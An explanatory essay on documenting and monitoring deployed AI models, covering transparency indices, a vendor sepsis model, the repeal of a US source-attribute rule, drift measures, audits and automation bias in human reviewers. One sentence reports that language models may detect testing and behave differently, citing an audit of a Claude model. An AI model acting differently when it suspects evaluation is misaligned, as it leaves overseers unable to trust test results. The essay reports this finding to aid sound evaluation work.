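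A company's customers seem to affect how much it discloses. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the other nine for disclosing the resources used to build their models. Business buyers may ask more questions, although four companies are too few to establish the reason. Companies that prepared their own reports for the index also scored considerably higher, so a low score can partly reflect unwillingness to take part. A high score shows only that a company has published certain kinds of information, which may include nothing about, for example, people with pacemakers.

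Vendors disclose less about agents. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes a survey of 30 leading agents, only four of which had formal safety and evaluation documents about the agent itself. A card for the underlying model is a poor substitute, because it does not describe what happens when a vendor connects that model to a browser and lets it act. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries. According to the AI Agent Index, which publishes the survey, 23% responded, and only four agents received substantive comments. Some vendors may have run tests whose results they share privately with customers or keep to themselves.

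### The buyer's approval file

When a committee copies the vendor's figures into its approval file, the file has the same gaps as the figures. The committee can check the figures against data from its own patients, but the comparison is harder than it sounds.

*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) reports such a check at two emergency departments of a large children's health system. When a child's score passed the threshold, an alert interrupted the nurse's work and prompted clinicians to call a "sepsis huddle". The model performed substantially worse than the vendor had reported when the researchers measured its accuracy using definitions that accounted for the hospital's threshold and when the alert appeared.

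A sepsis model's sensitivity can depend heavily on which alerts count. Suppose, as an invented example, that 85 of 100 children with sepsis pass the alert threshold during their visit, but 25 of them do so only after treatment has begun. Sensitivity is 85% if every alert counts and 60% if only alerts before treatment count. A vendor that reports only an AUC, which involves no single threshold, gives neither figure.

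The share of alerts that are correct also depends on the mix of patients. Only 1,114 of the 331,061 visits after the model's introduction involved sepsis, or about one in 300. At that prevalence, a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, again invented figures, would be correct in about 5% of its alerts. In a test sample where one child in 20 had sepsis, the same model would be correct in 46% of its alerts. A vendor could truthfully report the 46% figure to a hospital where only about 5% of alerts would be correct.

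The definition of sepsis is a further complication. *Predicting pediatric sepsis* (Joseph and Kaplan, 2025) describes three decades of attempts to agree on one for children. The latest, the Phoenix criteria, identify children at risk of dying from infection and were not designed for screening. A hospital that scores an early-warning tool against them is testing whether the tool predicts severe illness, not whether it identifies children who need attention now.

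The evaluation attributes the difficulty to local workflows, record-keeping habits and patient populations, so the gap between the vendor's results and the hospital's does not simply reflect exaggeration. Despite its weaker accuracy, the tool was not useless. After its introduction, children with sepsis received their first dose of fluid 16.7 minutes sooner on average. The average time to antibiotics fell from 112 to 102 minutes, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The 30-day death rate fell from 6.1% (45 of 741 children) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114), which could be chance.

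A comparison of two periods cannot show that the model caused these changes. The share of visits with a sepsis diagnosis also rose, from 0.28% to 0.34%. If the alerts led staff to diagnose milder cases, the death rate would fall even if no child received better care.

Even a sound approval file covers only the use the committee had in mind. Suppose the heart clinic approves the ECG tool for choosing extra patients to scan, and a manager later uses low scores to cancel scans that doctors have already ordered. The tool's sensitivity has not changed, but a patient it misses now loses the scan that would have found the disease. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule, because the manager may never have seen the file.

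### The US rule on source attributes

The last handover is to the doctor, whose screen may show a score and nothing about pacemakers. The United States tried to regulate this step. In 2023 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal agency that runs a certification programme for health record software, required makers of certified software to provide "source attributes" for predictive tools. The programme is voluntary, but Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule* gives the government's estimate that certified software supported care at more than 96% of hospitals.

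The requirement took effect in January 2025 and covered 31 attributes, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on the rule's repeal. The attributes included who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data, its measured performance, and its monitoring plan. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) also lists uses outside the tool's scope. The ECG company could have mentioned pacemakers under several of these attributes.

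The requirement applied only to predictive tools that a software maker supplied as part of its certified product, according to ONC's *Decision Support Interventions*, so a tool that a hospital bought elsewhere and connected itself would probably not have been covered. Software makers also did not have to show the information beside the score. HIMSS notes that they could instead place it further down in the menus or link to it.

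ONC has repealed the requirement in a new rule, HTI-5, released on 26 October 2026. The rule ends the duties to display source attributes, keep them up to date and manage the risks of predictive tools, according to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's auditor, gives 28 December 2026 as the date when most of the rule takes effect, and the old duties remain in force until then. After that, vendors may still publish the information and hospitals may still demand it in their contracts, but certification will no longer require it.

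ONC was more cautious about other parts of the programme. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC proposed removing 34 of the 60 certification criteria. The final rule removed 14. ONC still removed the source attributes, although a large majority of those who commented on them wanted to keep them.

### Whether documentation is worth its cost

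ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while caring for patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. At the proposal stage, it also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. The government expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $108.1 million a year, a present value of about $1.55 billion if the saving continues indefinitely and is discounted at 7% a year. The source attributes account for only part of that saving.

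A nurse on a night shift has no time to study a tool's training data, and documents can't protect patients if nobody reads them. Nonalgorithmic concedes this but argues that the documents mattered mainly to the people in a hospital who buy, approve and oversee its tools, not to bedside clinicians. The old rule fits this reading, since it required access only for "a limited set of identified users", as Healthcare Dive put it. A committee member who reads a card before a purchase can affect the care of every later patient, but would barely change a count of how often staff open it.

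The reply shows that ONC relied on a poor measure, but it does not show that the cards improved any hospital's decisions. Showing that would require comparing what committees approve, or how clinicians act, with and without the information. The requirement was less than two years old when ONC repealed it, which left little time for such a comparison.

ONC's argument about other regulators is weaker, because the FDA's review of medical devices does not cover many of the decision tools in health records. Nonalgorithmic observes that the only remaining federal safeguard for those tools is the rule against discrimination. That rule does not obviously apply to a case involving a pacemaker. The essay advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again with every update. A large hospital system can probably insist on this, but a small clinic may have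 to accept the vendor's standard terms.

Nonalgorithmic also uses Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, to show the value of keeping records. In a Medicare pilot, AI helps decide in advance whether the insurer will pay for a treatment. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved more than half of them, raising the total to 84%. The vendors earn part of their income from savings on denials. A buyer would want to know that, but the example gives little support to the old source attributes, which applied to certified health records and not to an insurer's contractors. An AI that passes doubtful requests to a clinician has also not necessarily made a mistake.

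### Putting the limitation where the decision is

Both sides' arguments favour a design that relies less on the reader. If the developer knows that the ECG tool fails on people with pacemakers, the software can check the patient's record for a pacemaker and either withhold the score or show a one-line warning next to it. Withholding the score is a form of abstention that does not depend on the model's confidence. If the tool did this at the heart clinic, it would score 70% of heart failure patients and detect the condition in 90% of those. The other 30% would go straight to a doctor or a scan.

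A warning is less disruptive than withholding the score, but it adds to the messages that staff already click past. There is little direct evidence for either design. Ardic and Dinc offer a template for telling clinicians about a tool's limits, but they describe it as a concept rather than a validated instrument.

They also propose a site acceptance test, in which a hospital checks a tool locally before relying on it. This can reveal a limitation that is missing from the paperwork. The heart clinic would not need many records. Among 20 past patients with both heart failure and a pacemaker, a tool with 90% sensitivity would detect about 18, and the invented tool about 9. But someone at the clinic would have to think of testing those patients separately, and the pacemaker would have to be recorded where software can search for it. If it is mentioned only in a scanned letter from another hospital,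 the doctor will see an ordinary score, with no sign that it may be unreliable.

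## Monitoring a model when correct answers arrive late or never

A local test shows how a model performs on the records that a hospital or bank has today, but the patients, borrowers, software and working habits around the model later change. To learn whether the model still works, someone has to compare its outputs with the correct answers again, and those can take anywhere from a day to several years to arrive. A bank may wait a year or more to see whether a borrower defaults, and it never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan.

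The wait for correct answers can vary widely within one organisation. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in use at a large healthcare organisation. Staff knew within one to three days whether a patient had gone into intensive care, but determining whether a patient had sepsis took three days to two weeks, and confirming some outpatient diagnoses took two to eight weeks. Until the correct answers arrive, an organisation can monitor only proxies for accuracy. The warning signs in this table are invented.

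| What to watch | When it is available | Example of a warning sign | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | At once | A blood test result is missing for 30% of patients, up from 5% | Whether the outputs are wrong |
| Outputs | At once | The share of applicants scored as high risk doubles | Whether the applicants or the model changed |
| Staff responses | Hours to days | Staff override twice as many outputs | Whether the staff or the model is right |
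| Outcomes | Days to years | More borrowers default than the model predicted | What would have happened to rejected applicants |

*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. Six groups tracked their models' predictions, five tracked input data, and four tracked outcomes such as sales or prevented losses. Predictions are popular to track because most upstream faults eventually shift them. One team expected about 5% of its predictions to be positive and would treat a jump to 20% as a clear sign that something was wrong with either the population or the model.

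The faults these teams described were mostly mundane, such as tables that had not refreshed or fields that arrived empty. One team noticed after a few months that a filter had been discarding a quarter of its data. Another found an empty input only because its model began producing fewer predictions.

### Measuring drift

The population stability index (PSI) measures how far a variable has moved from its earlier distribution. It is the most widely used measure of its kind in credit scoring, according to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023). An analyst divides the variable into bins, then compares each bin's expected share e, taken from a reference period, with its actual share a:

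PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a ÷ e)

Suppose a bank sorted last year's loan applicants into four equal-sized groups by income, and this year's applicants fall into the same income bands in different proportions.

| Income band | Expected share | Actual share | a − e | ln(a ÷ e) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25% | 10% | −0.15 | −0.916 | 0.137 |
| Lower middle | 25% | 20% | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.011 |
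| Upper middle | 25% | 30% | 0.05 | 0.182 | 0.009 |
| Highest | 25% | 40% | 0.15 | 0.470 | 0.071 |
| All | 100% | 100% | | | 0.228 |

Under a common rule, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. The bank's PSI of 0.23 would therefore raise no alarm, although the share of applicants in the lowest band has fallen by more than half.

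The rule also ignores sample size. When nothing has changed, a rescaled PSI follows a chi-square distribution, so an analyst can calculate how large a value chance alone would produce. With four bins and a very large reference group, the PSI for a sample of n applicants will exceed 7.8 ÷ n about one time in twenty. For a branch with 30 applicants a month, that limit is 0.26, so the branch would get a false alarm roughly every twenty months. For 10,000 applicants, the limit is 0.0008, so a PSI of 0.05 would indicate a real change, though perhaps one too small to matter.

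If a bin that used to contain applicants is now empty, the PSI becomes infinite, and the analyst must merge bins or choose another measure. The index also measures only one variable at a time. If young applicants' incomes have gone from low to high and older applicants' incomes from high to low, the PSI can be zero for both age and income.

### Drift without harm and harm without drift

Suppose the bank's model misclassifies 10% of applicants in both age groups, under 40 and over 40. The share of older applicants then rises from 50% to 80%. The PSI for age is 0.42, well above the alarm level, but the model is still right 90% of the time. If the model had been more accurate for older applicants, its overall accuracy would have improved.

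Now suppose interest rates rise. The same kinds of people apply, with the same incomes and debts, but borrowers at every income level default twice as often, 10% of the time instead of 5%. The PSI is zero for every input and for the model's scores, because the mix of applicants hasn't changed. The model's risk estimates are now half what they should be, and the bank won't find out until the loans go bad.

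A drift alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, but by itself it is weak evidence about accuracy. The practitioners in the focus groups got many such alarms. "Tricky thing is, they naturally go up or down," one said of the measures on the dashboard. That team reduced false alarms by reacting only when several signals moved together, for example when an input had more missing values and the predictions also shifted. This rule would miss the bank's interest-rate problem, since none of its signals moves. Retraining the model automatically after every shift is also risky. A practitioner in the same focus group described models that had adapted to a temporary event and then performed worse when it ended.

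In Kopanitsa's four hospital systems, the mix of patients was a poor indicator of problems. The organisation left the models and thresholds unchanged for 18 to 24 months, and each system made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions in that time. The table shows two measures of performance before deployment, in the first six months of use, and afterwards.

| System | AUC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
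| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82 → 0.81 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.88 → 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 → 0.79 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.86 → 0.69 |
| Outpatient diagnosis | 0.84 → 0.83 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.93 → 0.85 |
| Risk from scans | 0.86 → 0.83 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.95 → 0.89 |

The calibration slope should be 1. A slope of 0.71 means that when the model puts one patient's odds at ten times another's, the real odds differ only about fivefold (10 to the power 0.71). In the intensive care and sepsis systems, the slope clearly fell within six months while the AUC barely moved, so a hospital that tracked only the AUC would have noticed the decline late. The system that read scans fits this pattern less well, because its AUC fell early and its slope moved little.

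Kopanitsa then compared the calibration slope with signals available at the moment of prediction. The slope fell most when more inputs were missing. Late data and changes in which inputs were available were also associated with a lower slope in most systems, while changes in patient demographics were almost unrelated to it. The missing inputs were often recent vital signs, pending laboratory results or unfinished notes. Data from four systems in one organisation cannot show that the gaps caused the decline, and sometimes the gaps grew at the same time as the decline rather than before it. But counting missing and late fields is a sensible place to start because it is easy and needs no ground truth.

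Software can also hide gaps in the data. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a system that relied on a customer profile service. When the service began to time out, the system filled in stored or default values, so the records still had a valid format and the logs showed no failures. The system wrongly approved some requests, and the team found the cause only by matching the periods when the service was slow with changes in the system's decisions. Pandey gives no figures for this case. A deployer can guard against this problem by counting default and out-of-date values as missing.

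### When accuracy stays flat

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) calls a measure blind to a failure if its reading matches that of a healthy system and no other measure in use reveals the problem. Bajaj separates failures that no available signal could expose from those that a known check would have caught if someone had installed it. The filter that discarded a quarter of one team's data was the second kind, because counting the records would have exposed it.

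Of 36 incidents that Bajaj verified from public sources, 53% were silent, meaning they came to light only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, typically weeks or months later. This figure does not estimate how often AI failures are silent, because public records omit undiscovered failures and rarely include minor ones. Bajaj also uses the term AI loosely, including the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software, in use since 1999, among the leading examples.

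Pandey's study used simulated data to show a system whose accuracy stayed flat while the variety of its outputs collapsed, though Bajaj cites it as empirical evidence. Pandey generated five weekly sets of 100 recommendations, drawn from 20 categories in the first two weeks, 8 in the next two, and 3 in the last, and set accuracy at 0.86 to 0.88 throughout. The number of categories divided by the number of outputs fell from 0.20 to 0.03. Bajaj discloses that Pandey was also the independent annotator who checked Bajaj's classifications.

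The simulation shows that accuracy and variety are separate quantities, but not how often real systems lose one and keep the other. Pandey reports one real case, again without detailed figures. A recommendation system with a good AUC showed people repetitive content for one to two weeks before an audit of variety confirmed the problem.

The simulation also shows that entropy, the measure of variety Pandey recommends, can stay high while categories disappear from a model's outputs. Entropy is 1 when outputs are spread evenly over the categories and 0 when they all fall into one. It was 0.98 with 20 categories in use, 0.97 with 8, and 0.87 with 3 left in the last week. The calculation appears to compare the outputs with an even spread over only the categories still in use. Measured against the original 20, entropy in the last week would have been about 0.32.

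### Estimating accuracy from confidence

If a model's confidence is calibrated, an analyst can estimate its accuracy from its average confidence, without waiting for the correct answers. Most models' confidence needs correcting first. The hypothetical model in the earlier calibration table had an average confidence of 83% but was right 73% of the time. Its outputs fell into four groups by confidence, and from the least confident group to the most, 53%, 65%, 75% and 81% of outputs were correct. To correct the model's confidence, an analyst can replace each output's stated confidence with the share correct in its group.

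In the original test, the four groups held 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the outputs. Suppose that six months later they hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, because the model is receiving harder cases. The estimate becomes:

(0.4 × 0.53) + (0.3 × 0.65) + (0.2 × 0.75) + (0.1 × 0.81) = 0.64

The analyst can report a probable fall from 73% to 64% on the same day. Without the correction, the estimate would have been 70%.

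This works only if outputs at a given confidence are right as often as they were before. That is a fair assumption when cases have become harder in familiar ways. It fails when the link between inputs and answers changes, as it did for the bank when interest rates rose. Every applicant's score stayed the same, so the estimate would have too. The assumption can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. The method depends on stable calibration, which Kopanitsa found was the first thing to deteriorate in most of the hospital systems. A deployer who uses these estimates therefore needs a regular supply of checked outputs to update the correction.

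Organisations can also check a model without ground truth by sending it the same request in two different forms. Pandey describes a service that decided whether a user could access a resource, and sometimes gave different answers depending on whether the request came through a web page or from another program. Two opposite decisions on one request cannot both be right, so if 10% of such pairs disagree, at least 5% of the decisions are wrong. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the decisions are right, because both may share the same mistake.

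### Auditing a random sample

The most dependable method is to select outputs at random and have someone determine the correct answer for each. Complaints and overrides can't replace this because they only cover cases that somebody already doubted.

An audit that finds no errors only puts an upper limit on the error rate. If 1% of a model's outputs were wrong, reviewers who checked 300 of them would still have about a 5% chance of finding no errors (0.99^300). A clean audit of that size therefore shows with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 1%. An agency that decides 200,000 claims a year could still be making up to about 2,000 wrong decisions. At the same confidence level, the limit after n checks without an error is roughly 3 ÷ n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks without an error.

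Auditing a small random sample of the cases a model did not flag can expose a large failure. At Michigan Medicine, the original Epic sepsis model gave no alert in 31,484 hospitalisations, of which 1,709 involved sepsis. A random sample of 300 of these records would have contained about 16 sepsis cases, from which the hospital could have estimated that the model missed between about 900 and 2,500. The model caught 843 cases. If the hospital had also known that figure from checking the alerts, it could have estimated the model's sensitivity at between 25% and 48%, which means the model missed more than half of all sepsis cases.

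Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, propose an audit for tools that would report normal chest X-rays with no radiologist involved, which British rules do not yet allow. Radiologists would report a random selection of the X-rays that the tool called normal. Radiology departments now check quality partly by looking for discrepancies between reports, but they cannot do this when no human writes a report.

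Suppose that 400 of every 1,000 X-rays are abnormal and that the tool clears half of the normal ones. With a sensitivity of 99%, it would miss 4 abnormal X-rays and clear 304 in all, so an audit of 300 cleared X-rays should find about 4 misses. If sensitivity dropped to 97%, the same audit should find about 12. Radiologists would usually notice that difference. The audit depends on them reading the X-rays correctly, though, so it would not catch a sign that both they and the tool tend to overlook.

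### Comparing two versions

When a vendor offers an update, the deployer needs to know whether it is worse than the current version. Small differences are hard to detect. If each version is tested on its own random set of n cases, the number needed is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a fall from 80% to 77%:

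n = 7.84 × (0.160 + 0.177) ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 2,900

A clinic that checks 20 outputs a week would need almost three years to collect 2,900 for one version. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% takes only about 290 cases.

Testing both versions on the same cases takes far fewer cases. Suppose the update introduces errors in 5% of cases and corrects errors in 2%. Accuracy again falls by three percentage points, but about 610 shared cases are now enough. For yes-or-no outputs, reviewers need the right answer only for the roughly 43 cases where the versions disagree, because when they agree, both are right or both are wrong. Reviewers can then tell which version is more accurate, but not how accurate either one is.

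Shadow running gathers such comparisons from live cases. The new version processes real inputs, with the gaps and delays of ordinary work, and the organisation records its outputs. Mass General Brigham ran Epic's newer sepsis model in this way. Nobody acts on the outputs, so mistakes in them harm no one, but the organisation cannot learn how staff will respond to them. It also has to pay for running two systems.

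In a gradual release, the new version handles a small share of real cases, and the organisation increases the share if no problem appears. Suppose a company handles 1,000 cases a day and gives the new version 5% of them. If accuracy has dropped from 80% to 60%, the company can usually detect the drop by comparing about 50 of the new version's cases, or one day's worth, with the much larger number handled by the old version. Detecting a drop to 77% would take about 1,600 cases, or a month. Both estimates apply only if the company learns the right answers immediately. If the answers arrive eight weeks later, the company must either hold the release at 5% for two months or expand it without knowing whether accuracy has dropped.

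Recent language models can suspect that they are being tested, so their test results may not match their behaviour in use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge model linked such suspicion to a choice Mythos made.

### When acting on a prediction erases the outcome

Sometimes the right answer never arrives because the organisation acted on the prediction. Suppose a hospital model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Staff treat all 100 and prevent half of the 60 deteriorations. The records then show that 30 flagged patients deteriorated, so only 30% of the flags appear correct, although 60% were. If a better treatment had prevented 50 deteriorations, only 10% would appear correct. Retraining the model on these records would teach it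 to underestimate the risk to such patients if they are left untreated.

The opposite error occurs when an organisation checks only the cases its model flags. If a benefits agency investigates only flagged claims, it will find fraud only among those claims, and the model will appear to miss none.

A direct remedy is to have the model make predictions for a small random group of cases without acting on them. Teams in two of the focus groups did this, and one practitioner called these cases "control traffic". A bank could similarly approve a random 200 of the applicants its model would reject. If 30% of them defaulted and each default lost the bank $5,000, the test would cost about $300,000, less the interest from the other borrowers. The bank would learn the default rate among rejected applicants to within about six percentage points.

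Holdout groups are harder to justify in a hospital, where they mean withholding treatment from patients the model has flagged. A period of shadow running before launch may therefore be the last chance to observe what happens when nobody acts on the model's predictions. Leest and colleagues found that regulation and business risk also ruled out holdout groups for teams in two of the sessions. One of these teams asked affected customers afterwards whether the intervention had been appropriate. Their answers give some evidence about unnecessary interventions but none about the cases the model missed.

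### How much monitoring organisations do

Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, analysed the American Hospital Association's survey and found that in 2024, 58.1% of US hospitals using machine learning evaluated and monitored it after implementation. That year, 70.7% had checked all or most of their models for accuracy, up from 62.6% a year earlier, and 56.9% had checked them for bias, up from 45%. The share of hospitals that did not know who had developed their models rose from 1.0% to 16.8%.

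Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, used the same 2024 survey but counted hospitals with any predictive model, including simpler statistical ones. They found that 53.3% monitored most or all of their models after deployment, while 32.6% did not check most of their models in any of the three ways. Only about half of hospitals responded, and both teams adjusted for this as far as they could. The answers are more than two years old and self-reported. Hospitals could have answered that they monitor their models whether they count missing fields or compare predictions with outcomes.

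Much of the day-to-day monitoring described in the focus groups was informal. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," one practitioner said, meaning that staff reported outputs that looked odd. Responsibility was also divided, with data engineers typically watching the source tables and the machine learning team watching the predictions. An alarm about predictions could therefore start a long search through other teams' systems. One such search, for a changed setting in the source data, took two weeks. Leest and colleagues relied on participants' accounts and did not inspect dashboards or alert settings, so actual practice may be better or worse than described.

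Hospitals with no monitoring team could buy monitoring as a service. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulated trial of one such platform at two National Health Service (NHS) trusts, which run public hospitals in England. In the simulation, two commercial AI tools read 1,462 old chest X-rays. The platform is federated, so X-rays stay at each trust and only summary results go to a central dashboard. Some of the researchers are affiliated with Newton's Tree, the company behind the platform.

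Testing for a change every week, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, gives a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. To deal with this problem, the platform instead keeps a running total, called a cumulative sum. Luis and colleagues first estimated how likely each tool was to report a given finding, based on the patient's age and sex. Suppose that chance, p, is 10% and the aim is to detect a doubling of the odds. Each X-ray on which the tool reports the finding adds ln(2 ÷ (1 + p)), or 0.60, to the total, and every other X-ray adds ln(1 ÷ (1 + p)), or −0.10. The total tends to fall while the tool reports the finding 10% of the time, and to climb if the odds double, which raises the rate to 18%. The platform raises an alarm when the total crosses a limit, which the researchers set by simulation so that a stable tool would have about a 5% chance of crossing it during the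 whole study.

Four findings set off alarms, three from one tool and one from the other. Some of these alarms may have been due to chance, because the researchers ran separate charts for every finding in both directions and did not correct for the number of charts. A tool with 20 findings would need 40 charts, of which about two would give a false alarm. Without ground truth, the researchers could not tell whether any of the detected changes made the tools less accurate.

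The platform flagged 78 of 898 X-rays as unusual, and most had a visible cause such as poor positioning or an implant. This count is not evidence of drift or its absence, because the researchers calculated the threshold from the same X-rays, using a method that would flag nearly a tenth of them whatever their quality. They also tracked how often human readers accepted the AI's output. The acceptance rate stayed level at one trust, and at the other it rose from about 70% to about 83% over ten sessions. The readers there may have learned that the tool was reliable, or they may have begun to check it less carefully.

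The input and output results come from only one of the two trusts because the platform kept raw monitoring data for 30 days, and the researchers extracted the other trust's data after that. Confirming a diagnosis took up to eight weeks for one of Kopanitsa's systems, so a hospital with the same 30-day limit could delete the record of a prediction before learning whether it was right.

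## Human review and automation bias

Many organisations have a person check an AI system's outputs before anyone acts on them. A reviewer who spots a wrong output can prevent harm, and the organisation learns of the failure if the reviewer reports it. But reviewers usually see the system's answer before they settle on their own, and it influences them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output and discount evidence against it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a system's output even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

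Automation bias produces two kinds of error. Reviewers commit an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, as when a radiologist calls a healthy scan suspicious because the software marked it. They commit an error of omission when they miss something the system did not flag, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour because the software marked nothing.

### Experiments with radiologists

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

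| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists never rated the mammograms without a suggestion, so part of each gap reflects the help they got from correct suggestions. Still, even very experienced radiologists rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong.

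Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulging arteries) on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers chose the rating "unremarkable" 63% of the time without the AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers chose it 63% of the time in both cases. Each percentage comes from only 30 ratings, so a moderate effect on experts remains possible.

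Errors of omission matter more for silent failures, because nothing on the screen prompts the reviewer to look again. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tested ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 cases unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. On the 14 cancers that the tool had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026).

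False alarms did not have the same effect. On the 14 healthy cases that the tool had wrongly marked, readers recalled fewer women with the tool than without it, raising specificity from 21% to 39%. The marks came with suspicion scores, some as low as 10 out of 100, which may have reassured readers. Unlike a missing mark, a false mark also gives the reader a specific place to check.

These experiments do not show that AI makes breast screening worse. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez also reviews, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or the usual reading by two radiologists. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, and specificity was the same. With AI, readers can find more cancers overall but fewer of the ones the AI misses. In a hypothetical example, a tool marks 90% of cancers, and readers find 90% of the marked ones and 39%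 of the rest. They find 85% overall, which may well be more than they would have found alone. But if the tool marks only 60% of cancers after an update, readers will find only 70% overall, because they miss most of the cancers it doesn't mark.

### Why reviewers defer

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed earlier research and explained complacency and automation bias mainly through attention. They defined complacency as poor monitoring of an automated system and found that it appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. A nurse with six patients and a reliable alarm will sensibly spend more time on the patients than on checking the alarm. When the alarm fails, the nurse may not be looking at the information that would reveal the failure. They argued that automation bias depends on similar processes, even when contrary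 evidence is in front of the person. They found both problems in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and training or instructions did not prevent automation bias.

The eye-tracking results fit this account only loosely. On the cancers that the tool missed, readers' eyes paused on the image 0.44 times a second with the tool and 0.47 times without it, and each pause was about 0.02 seconds shorter. These differences seem small beside a 32-point fall in sensitivity. Readers may have looked at the tumours and judged them harmless, and researchers cannot distinguish this from inattention by eye tracking.

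Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argued that complacency is often the wrong explanation for automation bias. In their view, reviewers' errors can result from complex decisions under uncertainty, which depend on the case, the person's skill and the design of the tool. Deferring to the system can even be the best policy available. Suppose a system is right in 95% of yes-or-no cases, a reviewer working alone is right in 80%, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases they will disagree 230 times, and the system will be right in 190 of those. A reviewer who always insists on their own answer will correct 40 of the system's errors but introduce 190 new ones, while one who always defers will do neither.

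A reviewer can improve on an AI system's answers only by recognising which ones to overrule, and this is hard. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with people recruited online on the same questions. The model answered 68.9% correctly. On 8.9% of the questions, the model was wrong and the majority of people were right, so always choosing correctly between the two would have raised accuracy to about 78%. Choosing by confidence reached 69.3%, because the model was about as confident when wrong as when right. On the questions where the model was least certain, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. About two thirds of that gain came from people adopting correct suggestions, and the smaller improvement where the model was wrong was not statistically significant. The questions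 were difficult for people without special training, and experts might do better.

People also defer to other people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. A hospital that replaced its AI tool with advice from a senior colleague might therefore see similar errors.

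### Training, effort and attitudes

Reviewers trained to evaluate AI output critically can still be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included such training. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three cases. Blinded assessors scored this group's diagnostic reasoning 14 points lower, after adjustment, than that of the group with sound recommendations.

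If scores on the three unaltered cases were unaffected, scores on the altered ones were about 28 points lower. Some of that loss may reflect the lack of good advice rather than harm from bad advice, because no group worked without the model. All the physicians in the trial had been trained, so the course may have reduced the loss without eliminating it.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied a simpler task with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure "according to the AI", and judged whether that figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

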